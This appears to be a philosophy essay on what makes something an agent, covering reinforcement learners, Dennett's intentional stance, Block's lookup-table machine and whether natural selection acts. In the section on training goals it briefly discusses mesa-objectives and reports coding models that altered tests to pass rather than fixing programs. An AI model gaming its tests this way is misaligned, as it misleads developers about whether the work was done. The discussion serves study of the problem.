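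Räz, who requires agents to learn, says that people are not agents when they are born. By the same requirement, a bacterium that swims away from poison by an inherited mechanism would not be an agent either. On the autonomy account, the bacterium is clearly an agent. Learning may be the right test of whether the details of a system's behaviour are its own, but it is harder to see why an organism that maintains itself must learn before any of its behaviour can count as action.

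### Sensitivity to consequences

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but objects that Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, seems to meet all of them. During training, it receives a picture and gives each category a probability. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". The pattern comes to cause that answer because it correlates with pandas, just as with the bird and its pellets.

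Yet Butlin thinks it odd to call AlexNet an agent. Its function is to classify pictures, but having a function isn't enough for agency, since a heart has one too. He argues that AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to the consequences of its answers. If it labels a panda a teapot, the next picture is the same as if it had answered correctly. The feedback gives the right answer for the picture it has just seen, but no information about what comes next.

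In reinforcement learning, an action affects what the system will face afterwards. Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its name comes from Q-learning, a method of estimating how much reward will eventually follow from an action. After every action, the system corrects its estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

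Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the immediate reward. *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first room, the player can pick up a coin, which gives 1 point and ends the game, or go through a door, which gives no points. The second room has a chest worth 10 points, and opening it also ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each correction covers half of the difference.

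The first time the player goes through the door, its estimate for the door doesn't change, because its estimate for the chest is still zero. Then it opens the chest, and that estimate rises from 0 to 5. The second time, the door leads to a chest with an estimate of 5, so the estimate for the door rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. After two visits, the player therefore rates the door above the coin, whose estimate can never exceed 1, although the door itself has never earned any points. With more practice, the estimates approach 10 for the chest and 9 for the door.

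The player goes through the door because of what that makes possible. Philosophers call this instrumental value, and Butlin bases his own account of agency on it. He counts an entity as an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, and if that learning was sensitive to instrumental value. Learning is sensitive in this way if it takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. On this account, DQN is an agent but AlexNet is not.

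The account excludes some systems that engineers discuss as reinforcement learning, such as a program that must identify which of several slot machines pays best. The program learns from reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces, so it has no consequences to exploit beyond the payment itself.

Butlin does not apply his account in detail to living things, but he says it would be some evidence for the account if most animals qualified as agents and most populations did not. The prisoner's dilemma suggests that populations under selection do not qualify, because selection is not affected by how the spread of defectors worsens the situation for later generations. A reinforcement learner that controlled the share of cooperators and was rewarded with the population's average score could learn to keep the cooperators.

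### A player that plans

The player in the game with the coin and the chest stores a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number, but it stores nothing about where the door leads. Engineers call such a system model-free. A model-based system also learns what each action leads to, and can use this to compare courses of action before taking any of them. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the situation that follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. It adds up the expected rewards of each sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, then takes the first step of the best sequence. In the game with two rooms, it would calculate that taking the coin earns 1 point, while going through the door and then taking the chest earns 10.

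The two players behave the same way until something changes. Suppose each finishes practising, then starts one game in the second room and finds the chest empty. A planner that updates its table will take the coin at the start of the next game because, according to its table, the door now leads only to an empty chest.

The model-free player has lowered its estimate for the chest from 10 to 5, but its estimate for the door is still 9. It goes through the door again, and the estimate for the door drops to 6.75. With these numbers, the player makes four more trips to the chest before its estimate for the door falls below 1 and it takes the coin, even though it learned long before then that the chest is empty.

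Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks we may reasonably say that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can also act for reasons. The empty chest example shows why this view is attractive. The planner took the coin partly because its tables now showed the chest as empty, much as Fred walked to the fridge because of a belief and a desire. The model-free player's behaviour is closer to a habit.

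Some philosophers would start counting agents only at this point. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to make models of what would result from one's own actions, whether the thing that makes them is natural or artificial. The planner passes and the model-free player apparently fails. The accounts therefore disagree in more than one direction:

| System | Dretske's conditions | Butlin's account | Models the results of its actions | Maintains itself |
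|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model-free game-player | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planner that learns its model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner with a model from its programmer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium with inherited responses | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Butlin denies that a planner is an agent if the programmer supplied its model, because it has learned nothing. But such a planner would choose between the coin and the chest by the same calculation as one that had learned its model by exploring the rooms. The learning requirement looks least convincing in this case, since the two systems differ only in how their tables were filled.

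### Whether the history of a system matters

Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how its outputs came about, so a system can remain an agent after it stops learning. Engineers often fix a system's weights once it plays a game well enough. If agency were the capacity to learn from consequences, the system would stop being an agent at that point. On Butlin's account, it still acts when it goes through a door because doing so led to reward during training. A new system with random weights does not yet act, and it becomes an agent gradually as learning explains more of what it does.

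Suppose we record every move of a skilled game-player and use the recording as the right answers in supervised learning. This could produce a second network that makes the same moves in the same situations. Butlin's reasoning also leads him to say that this copy is not an agent. It goes through a door, for example, because that was the labelled answer, and training would have taught it an answer that led nowhere just as readily. The moves' instrumental value explains why they are in the recording, but not how the copy learned them.

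Two networks could therefore behave identically, and even have the same weights, although only one of them was an agent. Butlin similarly accepts that a "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Most people would find that hard to believe, since the replica could walk and talk like any other adult.

Butlin's defence is that an account of action based only on what happens at the time could not distinguish AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a good reason to consider the history of simple systems, but a weaker one when a system works out the consequences of its actions as it acts. A network that learned by imitation might have to search ahead to reproduce a planner's moves, and it would then choose each move for what the move leads to. In his conclusion, Butlin mentions reasoning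 as well as learning as a possible source of sensitivity to instrumental value, so he may be able to count such a network as an agent.

### The goal of training and the goal of the trained system

History matters to Butlin partly because he wants agents to have standards of success. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, since hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. Learning can create standards in the same way, by preserving whatever had the right effects. Most of these standards apply to parts of a system, such as a group of weights whose function is to detect edges in a picture. Butlin says a system trained by reinforcement learning also has a goal, meaning a standard for the system as a whole, because the whole system interacts with its environment and the learning preserves whatever earns more reward over time.

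A system trained on a reward does not necessarily want the reward. The training program uses the reward to change the network's weights, and the network keeps only the behaviour those changes produce. Suppose a player in a corridor earns a point by touching a coin, and the coin is at the right-hand end in every training game. A network that heads for the coin and a network that simply runs to the right will earn the same points, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. If we then move the coin to the left-hand end, the second network runs away from it.

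Sober's account of selection for a trait still applies here. Training selected for reaching the coin, because touching the coin caused the reward and touching the right-hand wall did not. This describes the training process and doesn't guarantee that the network responds to coins, any more than selection for reproduction guarantees that animals want offspring.

In the corridor example, "goal" can also mean two things. If the network's history sets its goal, then the network that runs to the right still has reward as its goal and has failed by that standard. If its goal is whatever its behaviour is organised around, then its goal is the right-hand wall. Butlin explicitly means the first. His account does not describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit.

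*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the distinction its best-known names. The base objective is the measure that training uses. If the trained system itself searches for possibilities that score well on some objective, that objective is called the mesa-objective, with "mesa" as an opposite of "meta". Training does not ensure that the two objectives are the same. The term "mesa-objective" does not apply to the network in the corridor, which runs without searching for anything, but a planner could make the same mistake by planning routes to the wall. The argument was theoretical in 2019, and researchers have since produced the effect in video games.

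Designers can also choose a reward that doesn't match what they want. In 2025, developers of coding systems reported that models rewarded for passing tests had sometimes altered the tests instead of fixing the program. These models had learned something close to the base objective, but that objective differed from what the designers wanted. What the designer wants, what the training measures and what the trained system pursues can therefore all differ.

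Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that some goals do not fit into a single reward. One of their examples is an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose that foraging in the open brings 10 units of food a day and a 20 per cent risk of attack, that staying near cover brings 2 units and no risk, and that the animal's average risk must not exceed 10 per cent. It does best by foraging in the open half the time and staying near cover the other half, which brings an average of 6 units a day.

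No single reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk favours the behaviour we wanted, an even mix of days foraging in the open and days near cover. Foraging in the open every day scores highest if the penalty is below 0.4, and staying near cover every day scores highest if it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 every mixture scores the same, so the animal has no reason to choose half and half. A system that maximised such a reward perfectly could still have the wrong goal, because of the form of the reward rather than a fault in the learning.

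### The objection that the goals are borrowed

Even if a trained system pursues a goal, the goal may not be its own. Hamidi and Deacon write that the normativity of a system with an engineer's reward function is "borrowed, not generated". They argue that adding a reward for curiosity would not change this, because it replaces one human-designed objective with another.

Animals seem at first to have the same problem, since they did not choose what they find rewarding either. Hamidi and Deacon trace where an animal's rewards come from. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because its body needs to keep certain quantities, such as temperature or blood sugar, close to set points that come from evolution. But evolution has no purposes, so it cannot be the agent, and it requires organisms that already survive and reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon therefore think the explanation can end only with something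 that maintains itself.

A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because it burns up the wax it depends on. One model of a minimal agent combines two chemical processes that would each run down in the same way if left alone. In one, catalysts speed up the production of other catalysts. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. When the first process also supplies the molecules for the second, a container forms around the catalysts and stops them from drifting apart. If the container breaks, the reactions start again and build a new one. The resulting unit can succeed or fail at persisting, by a standard that nobody else had to set.

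Hamidi and Deacon present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency, and they admit that they have not shown how anything similar happens in a brain. Their proposal explains how standards of success could exist before any designers did, but it does not follow that every later agent must produce its own standards from scratch. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is pursuing something other than its own persistence, and a person who plays chess may have taken the aim of the game entirely from a teacher.

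The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws a stronger conclusion from similar premises. He thinks that algorithms only imitate agency and that "AI agent" is a misnomer. A software agent, on a definition he takes from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization". Jaeger concludes that it is always the individual or organisation that really acts. He gives three reasons why organisms are different:

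- **Self-manufacture:** organisms build their own parts and so have a goal of their own, which is to stay alive. People provide both an algorithm's goals and the environment in which it runs.
- **Embodiment:** the instructions in a cell are part of the chemistry that carries them out, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware.
- **A large world:** organisms must work out which problems matter, often from scarce or misleading information. An algorithm lives in a small world of well-defined data.

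Jaeger's claim about the small world is the easiest to challenge. He argued that no purely formal system could handle ambiguity or double meanings, yet current language models routinely explain puns and ask what a vague request means. He could answer that this is more mimicry. But if no performance could count against his claim, then the performance of machines does not support it either, and his case depends mainly on self-manufacture.

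A functionalist, who thinks that a goal is defined by its role in a system, will reply that the origin of a goal does not determine whose goal it is. Evolution gave people hunger, but they are still the ones who want to eat. Wong makes a similar point in *Interrogating artificial agency*, arguing that even if artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, artificial agents can still act. An employee who carries out a company's policy is still acting, even though she does so on the company's behalf.

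I think this reply defeats the objection from origins. It also shows that Jaeger's argument conflates where a goal came from with what is at stake for the thing that has it. The employee has a life outside the company's policy. A game-player that loses every game does not starve or fall apart, and its losses matter only to the people who wanted it to win. A robot that earned reward for recharging its battery would have slightly more at stake, but would still rely on a factory to replace its parts.

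### Language-model agents

On Butlin's account, the language models of 2022 were not agents. A model such as GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of existing texts, and its predictions never changed which word came next, so it could not learn to use one output to prepare for another. When people used the model to write, each word it produced became part of its next input, but its training had not prepared it to make use of this. Butlin's verdict would be different for a chatbot that could predict a user's replies and evaluate where the conversation might go, because it could choose its words for their effects.

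Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A model may have to edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and the reward depends on whether the final program works. The model's outputs change its later inputs, and training favours outputs that help later on. Systems trained this way appear to meet Butlin's conditions.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) described reinforcement learning and language agents as plausible routes to more robust forms of agency, and linked intentional agency to planning, memory and learning. Current systems can work on one programming task for hours, returning to the original aim after several approaches have failed. This is better evidence that a system pursues goals than a single fluent answer is, because the system tries different actions toward the same aim.

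The system's aim usually comes from a user's instruction, which may describe a task that never occurred in training. In that case, training has given the system a general tendency to carry out instructions. The aim is clearly borrowed from the user, but the system still has to work out which steps will achieve it. That can make it an agent on Butlin's account, but the autonomy account excludes it because it does nothing to build or maintain itself.

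## The argument that behaving like an agent is enough

Learning and self-maintenance both lie behind a system's behaviour. Someone who watches a language model work on a program for hours, change its approach when a test fails and stop when the program runs may not care about either. The model behaves as a programmer would, and we don't ask how programmers learned their trade before calling them agents. Applied to natural selection, the same thought becomes an argument with two premises:

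1. Nobody could tell the behaviour of natural selection apart from the behaviour of an agent.
2. If nobody can tell a thing apart from an agent by its behaviour, it is an agent.

There are parallel arguments for training processes and trained systems. The premises need separate tests, because the first might be false of natural selection even if the second were true.

### Turing's test and the table of answers

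The second premise goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss. He instead proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person in separate rooms. The computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing's test concerned thinking, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to accept a similar test for agency.

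People disagree about whether Turing meant to define thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block treats Turing's test as the source of a definition of intelligence, which he first improves because human judges are unreliable. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore removes the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

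He then describes an unintelligent machine with this capacity. Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle write down every one in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly whatever anyone types.

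An obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block considers a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. For a conversation of a hundred sentences, the number of combinations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the complete list of responses that Block's machine reads from. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but not to someone who uses behaviour as evidence of it, because any actual system that responds sensibly for hours on any subject must be doing something other than reading from a complete list.

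A defender of the definition could also require the responses to come from a process that avoids such an explosion of possibilities. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the definition would then include a condition on what happens inside the system.

Another objection to Block's argument is that it would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player doesn't need to understand the brilliant games that result.

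Block also denies that he is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds. He allows that Martians might process information very differently from us and still be intelligent. He rules out one way of producing behaviour but does not require any particular alternative.

Natural selection differs from the table machine and the chess player because there is nobody else whose intelligence it could be reflecting, but this does little to strengthen the case that it is an agent. Block points out that the machine's list could logically have come into existence without any programmers, and he would think the machine no more intelligent if it had. He thinks it lacks a certain richness in how it processes information. He admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is, so his argument shows that behaviour is not always enough but does not identify what else to look for.

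### Patterns that are really there

Dennett supports the second premise with an argument about prediction, which does not depend on fooling anyone. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it will do given what it believes and wants. For example, we predict that a driver who sees an obstacle and does not want to crash will brake. If this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in many kinds of situation, Dennett counts the system as a true believer.

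This can make it sound as though people have beliefs only because others choose to see them that way. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett notes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have attacked Dennett for such remarks, often intemperately. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that the intentional stance reveals patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them.

His test for a real pattern is whether it allows a shorter description. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, that shows five black bars. Describing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It takes far fewer to say "ten black, ten white, and so on". If some dots are the wrong colour, an exact description must also list the exceptions. With the most efficient code, these take roughly:

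| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer words than describing every dot. At 50 per cent, it is no longer shorter, so there is no pattern left. Dennett also illustrates the point with betting. Someone who used a real but noisy pattern to bet on the colour of the next dot would lose some bets and still get rich.

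He applies this to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange a few trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying Conway's rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good chess player would do. Anyone who used only the first method would miss a real pattern, even though every cell obeys the rule and no cell contains a desire to win.

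Dennett accepts that this can leave some questions without answers. Suppose Brown and Jones explain the same woman's behaviour by different sets of beliefs and desires. Both usually predict her correctly, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each can treat a wrong prediction as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct. On his view, then, a thing's behaviour could show that it is an agent without settling exactly what it wants.

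The chess-playing grid illustrates why goals need not be separate objects inside a system. But the table machine is a problem for Dennett's test, because we could predict its answers by treating it as a thoughtful person. His defenders can reply that no such machine could exist in a universe like ours, but this reply relies on a fact about how real systems must produce their answers.

### Real goals and as-if goals

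The philosopher John Searle objects to the second premise in a different way. He divides intentionality, the property of being about something, into intrinsic, derived and as-if (discussed in Jafarov, 2019). A thirsty person's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality because it is about water in its own right. The sentence "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality because it is about something only through the way people use it. A dry lawn that someone calls thirsty is an example of as-if intentionality, since it merely behaves in some respects as if it wanted water.

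According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that words get their meaning from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain, which is biologically more basic. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* describes a related distinction between features that exist independently of observers, such as the mass of an electron, and features that depend on observers, such as what a tool is for. If Searle is right, selection could behave exactly as if it wanted faster wolves without wanting anything.

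Nanay (2006) explains that Dennett responds by arguing that human intentionality is itself derived, rather than that machines can have intrinsic intentionality too. His example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where it cannot tell a local coin apart from a quarter. In the United States, accepting that coin was an error. Once the machine's new owner chooses it to accept the local coin, accepting the coin is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that the states of our brains likewise get their meaning from what natural selection favoured them for.

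The philosopher Christopher von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, agrees with Dennett that our minds come from a blind process but sees no reason to treat that process as intentional. Dennett wanted to prevent an endless regress in which each mind gets its intentionality from another. Von Bülow replies that the regress need not start, because human intentionality can come from something that has none, just as life can come from something that is not alive.

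This removes one reason for calling selection an agent, but it leaves open how to recognise intrinsic intentionality. Searle's distinction allows that a person and a robot could behave alike in every situation while only one of them really wants anything, but it does not identify which facts about the robot would settle the question. His objection is a reason to doubt that behaviour alone can prove intrinsic intentionality, so we still need other evidence to decide a new case.

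### Interpreting language models

Philosophers who build on Dennett's idea often call it interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it is the best way to make sense of its behavior. Language models have provided a practical test of this view.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* with an opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are like photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without creating new content. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even the new sentences that models produce can inherit their meaning from human writing.

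They see a harder problem when a model refers to something new. For example, a model might find an unusual fault in a program, call it "the Tuesday bug", and use the name consistently. No earlier writer used those words for that fault. If the model has intentions, a simple explanation is that it meant the name to refer to the fault. If it has none, defenders of bibliotechnism need another explanation that is equally good.

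*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions behind a model's design can make its sentences meaningful and true, even though its use of names is not connected to the human conversations in its training data. The model's words would then have derived intentionality, like the words in a book. This could explain what the model's phrase "the Tuesday bug" means, but it is less clear that it would explain what the model does next, such as returning an hour later to fix the bug.

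In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look at both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. They draw on research into the networks' internals to argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. According to the second premise, such research should be unnecessary, but in practice it is valuable because two models could give the same answers to a set of questions even if one had memorised the answers and the other had worked them out.

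### What to compare with an agent

The first premise is hard to test until we decide what counts as the behaviour of natural selection. Finished products, such as a hawk's wing, are results of selection rather than things selection does, even if the wing is as well suited to flying as anything an engineer could design.

Different processes can also produce very similar results. Dennett made pictures of black bars with two programs. One printed alternating blocks of black and white and then added random errors. The other started with blurred clusters of dots, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave all three the colour of the majority. The bars look much the same, but the second method more often leaves an edge slightly out of place. Dennett says it can be sensible to ignore such differences. That is reasonable if we only want to describe the bars, but the edges matter if we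 want to know which program made them.

Animals have misplaced edges of this kind. The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. On the left side, it runs down the neck past the voice box, loops under the main artery in the chest and runs back up. In a giraffe, this detour adds several metres. In our fishlike ancestors, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route behind an artery that supplied the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved further from the head, the artery ended up in the chest, with the nerve still looped behind it. The nerve could lengthen through a series of small changes, but a direct route would have required rearranging the nerve and artery in the embryo.

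Someone planning a giraffe from scratch would probably have given the nerve a direct route. But human engineers also leave detours when they alter something that must keep working. After thirty years of monthly additions to a payroll system, for example, programmers may route data through parts that no longer serve a purpose. The nerve's detour is therefore strong evidence against a designer who was free to start again, but much weaker evidence against one who could make only small changes to a living animal.

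### Crossing a fitness valley

We can also ask how selection would respond if conditions were different. Suppose that bacteria of type *ab* have a fitness of 1 and that type *AB*, which differs in both genes, has a fitness of 1.2. Bacteria can only evolve from *ab* to *AB* through *Ab*, which has a fitness of 0.95, and each mutation happens about once in a million births. A planner would accept a temporary loss of 5 per cent to gain 20 per cent, but selection acts against *Ab*. If *Ab* starts as 1 per cent of the population and no new mutations occur, it falls to about 0.6 per cent after ten generations and 0.08 per cent after fifty.

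A large population can still cross the valley, because mutation keeps producing new *Ab* cells and a few of these mutate again before their descendants die out. The number of *Ab* cells settles at about:

population size × mutation rate ÷ 0.05

In a population of a billion, this is 20,000 cells, and they produce an *AB* cell about once every 50 generations. If the number of offspring varies at random in a standard way, roughly a third of *AB* cells leave lasting lines of descendants, so it takes about 160 generations on average for one that does to appear. In a population of ten thousand, it takes about 16 million generations.

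Now suppose that *AB* has a fitness of 2 instead of 1.2. A planner would have a much stronger reason to cross the valley, but *Ab* cells would be just as rare, and *AB* would still appear only once every 50 generations in the larger population. The extra fitness matters only after an *AB* cell exists, when it raises that cell's chance of leaving lasting descendants to about four in five.

This makes selection easy to tell apart from a planner, but a short-sighted agent might behave the same way. A hiker in thick fog who takes only uphill steps won't cross a valley to reach a higher mountain, but we would still call the hiker an agent.

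The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of short-sightedness. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would avoid a step that took it further from its goal. Average fitness fell from the first generation as defectors spread, so selection was not behaving like a short-sighted agent trying to raise average fitness.

Von Bülow raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Selection makes predators better at catching prey and makes prey better at escaping. A single agent that did both would be working against itself. He thinks the comparison with an agent is more likely to work if we consider one population at a time.

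Ordinary gradient descent resembles the hiker in the fog because it follows the slope at the current weights. A ridge of higher error can stop it from reaching a much better set of weights, unless a large step carries it across. The system it trains need not have this limitation. The game-player that learned to give up the coin for the chest behind the door accepted a small loss to get a larger gain. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for some trained systems than for the processes that produced them.

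### Mother Nature and reasons without a reasoner

Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but he treats it as an agent because it is so sensitive to reasons. Some ground-nesting birds flutter away from an approaching predator as if they had a broken wing. The predator follows what looks like an easy meal, and the chicks are more likely to survive. Protecting the chicks is a good reason for the behaviour, but the bird need not understand it. Dennett calls this a "free-floating rationale", a reason that explains why something exists even though nobody ever had it in mind. He calls the bird's ability "competence without comprehension".

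Dennett asks who appreciates the reason if the bird does not. In a passage that von Bülow quotes, he answers "Mother Nature herself" and immediately adds "That is to say: nobody". Dennett also writes that selection can choose a design for one reason and not another without representing either, which Fodor denied.

Dennett may not think Mother Nature is really an agent. Boda (2022), in *Sociophysics*, quotes him as saying that the patterns seen from the intentional stance concern living agents and the non-living agents they have made, and that he does not think there are any other non-living agents. This would exclude natural selection, which is not alive and which nobody made. Dennett may need only the weaker claim that we have to describe selection as an agent to understand what it does.

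Von Bülow rejects the weaker claim as well. To take the intentional stance, we must ascribe beliefs as well as desires. We could say that Mother Nature wants animals to reproduce and believes that sharp eyesight will help them. For animals in a dark cave, we could say she believes that the resources needed for eyes are better used for something else.

We need beliefs to explain people's behaviour partly because beliefs can be false. A driver who mistakes the clutch for the brake fails to stop, although he wants to. Von Bülow asks when Mother Nature could make a similar mistake. Sharp-eyed animals might all happen to be struck by lightning, but this is hardly likely to continue for many generations in a large population. We therefore never need to cite a false belief of Mother Nature's to explain why a trait spread, and her beliefs add nothing to the explanation that the trait helped.

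Von Bülow underestimates how often a harmful trait can spread by chance. In an asexual population of a hundred, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent has about a 0.9 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, compared with 1 per cent for a mutation that has no effect on fitness. In a population of ten thousand, its chance is practically zero. Small populations can therefore evolve in ways that look like mistakes. But we can explain these by the size of the population and the weakness of the effect, so his conclusion still holds.

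Someone who thinks Mother Nature is an agent could also point to the human taste for sugar, which looks like the result of an outdated belief that sugar is scarce. But the past scarcity of sugar explains the taste without anyone having held that belief.

### Von Bülow's selection stance

Von Bülow does not think the physical stance is enough to understand evolution, because a list of which molecules went where would not explain why birds pretend to be injured. He does not think the design stance applies either. Archaeologists who find the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole, because the two parts had to fit together. The mechanism of natural selection has no parts that fit together in this way, because nothing designed it.

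He proposes a selection stance between the two. In this stance, we assume only that a process keeps favouring things with more of some quality, and that in the long run the things that remain have more of it. For natural selection, this quality is the ability to reproduce. To predict which traits will spread, we work out which ones help organisms reproduce in their surroundings.

That may still require the intentional stance. We cannot see why pretending to be injured helps a bird without considering what the predator will think. But here we treat the predator, not natural selection, as an agent. Von Bülow thinks that this keeps everything useful in Dennett's free-floating rationales. The reason for the bird's behaviour is a fact about what helps birds to reproduce, and that fact can be real even if no one appreciates it.

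The disagreement is partly about whether the intentional stance or the design stance is more basic. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan says Dennett takes the intentional stance to be more basic, so that we have to interpret even natural designs as if they had an author. Von Bülow objects that rational agents are themselves excellent examples of design, so if every design needed an agent, we would have to ask who designed Mother Nature.

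He admits that his arguments are persuasive rather than compelling, and that he has not worked out a formal version of the selection stance. The stance is also very broad, since he suggests applying it to the immune system, to learning by reward and punishment, and perhaps even to the increase of entropy in physics. This breadth would be a serious problem if the stance were a test of agency, but applying it to something does not imply that the thing is an agent.

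Von Bülow also applies it to genetic algorithms, which breed and select possible solutions to a problem. It suits gradient descent less well, because ordinary training has no population of competitors. The design stance is enough for gradient descent, since engineers built the training program to reduce a particular measure of error, and knowing this lets us predict most of what the program does without ascribing beliefs to it.

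### Rivers, thermostats and markets

If behaving like an agent were enough, we might have to count a river as an agent because it finds its way to the sea. It goes around hills, wears through soft rock and resumes its course after a flood. The usual reply is that we should treat something as an agent only if this helps us to predict it. Von Bülow gives the example of an oxygen atom that "wants" to complete its outer shell of electrons. This description gives us hardly any predictions that chemistry does not.

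The river is a worse case, because treating it as an agent can lead to wrong predictions. If it wanted to reach the sea, we would expect it to look for another route when high ground blocked its way. The River Jordan flows into the Dead Sea, which has no outlet, and its water stays there until it evaporates. The explanation that water flows downhill is simpler and more accurate.

However, the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance to thermostats. A thermostat can make a lasting mistake, which von Bülow's Mother Nature cannot. If someone leaves a lamp beside it, it keeps the heating off while the rest of the room gets cold. We could say that it wants the room to be warm and wrongly believes that it is, but we could predict the same behavior from the rule that it turns the heating on when its own sensor falls below 19 degrees. The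 possibility of error is therefore not enough to make attributing beliefs useful.

A market is harder to dismiss, because nobody could predict prices by following every atom or even every shopper. Suppose that when a loaf costs *P*, customers want 100 − 2*P* loaves and bakers offer 3*P*. Supply equals demand at a price of 20. If bakers lower their prices when bread is left over and raise them when it runs out, the price will tend towards 20. We could describe the market as an agent that wants to sell every loaf and serve every customer.

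Suppose the government then forbids any price above 10. At that price, customers want 80 loaves but bakers offer only 30. An agent that wanted supply to match demand would look for another way to achieve it. Some customers may buy bread illegally, but we can explain that by what they want, without supposing that the market wants anything. The two formulas already predict the shortage, and assuming that the market has a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

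The market example shows a weakness in the test from *Real Patterns*, which counts a pattern as real if it gives us a shorter description than listing every detail. Describing a market as an agent easily passes this test, but so do many other descriptions, so passing doesn't establish whether there is an agent or only some simpler regularity. *Geometry Matters* describes a stricter proposal by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who argues that a pattern is less likely to be real if finding it takes a complicated interpretation. For agency, we should also compare the description in terms of beliefs and goals with the best simple description that leaves them out.

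### The version that survives

The original second premise fails as a definition, because Block's machine could in principle behave like an agent while only looking up answers. The first premise fails for natural selection. But a more modest argument is still a good one:

1. Ascribing beliefs and goals to a thing predicts its behaviour well, including in conditions that are new to it.
2. No description of similar simplicity that leaves out beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour as well.
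3. Therefore it is probably an agent.

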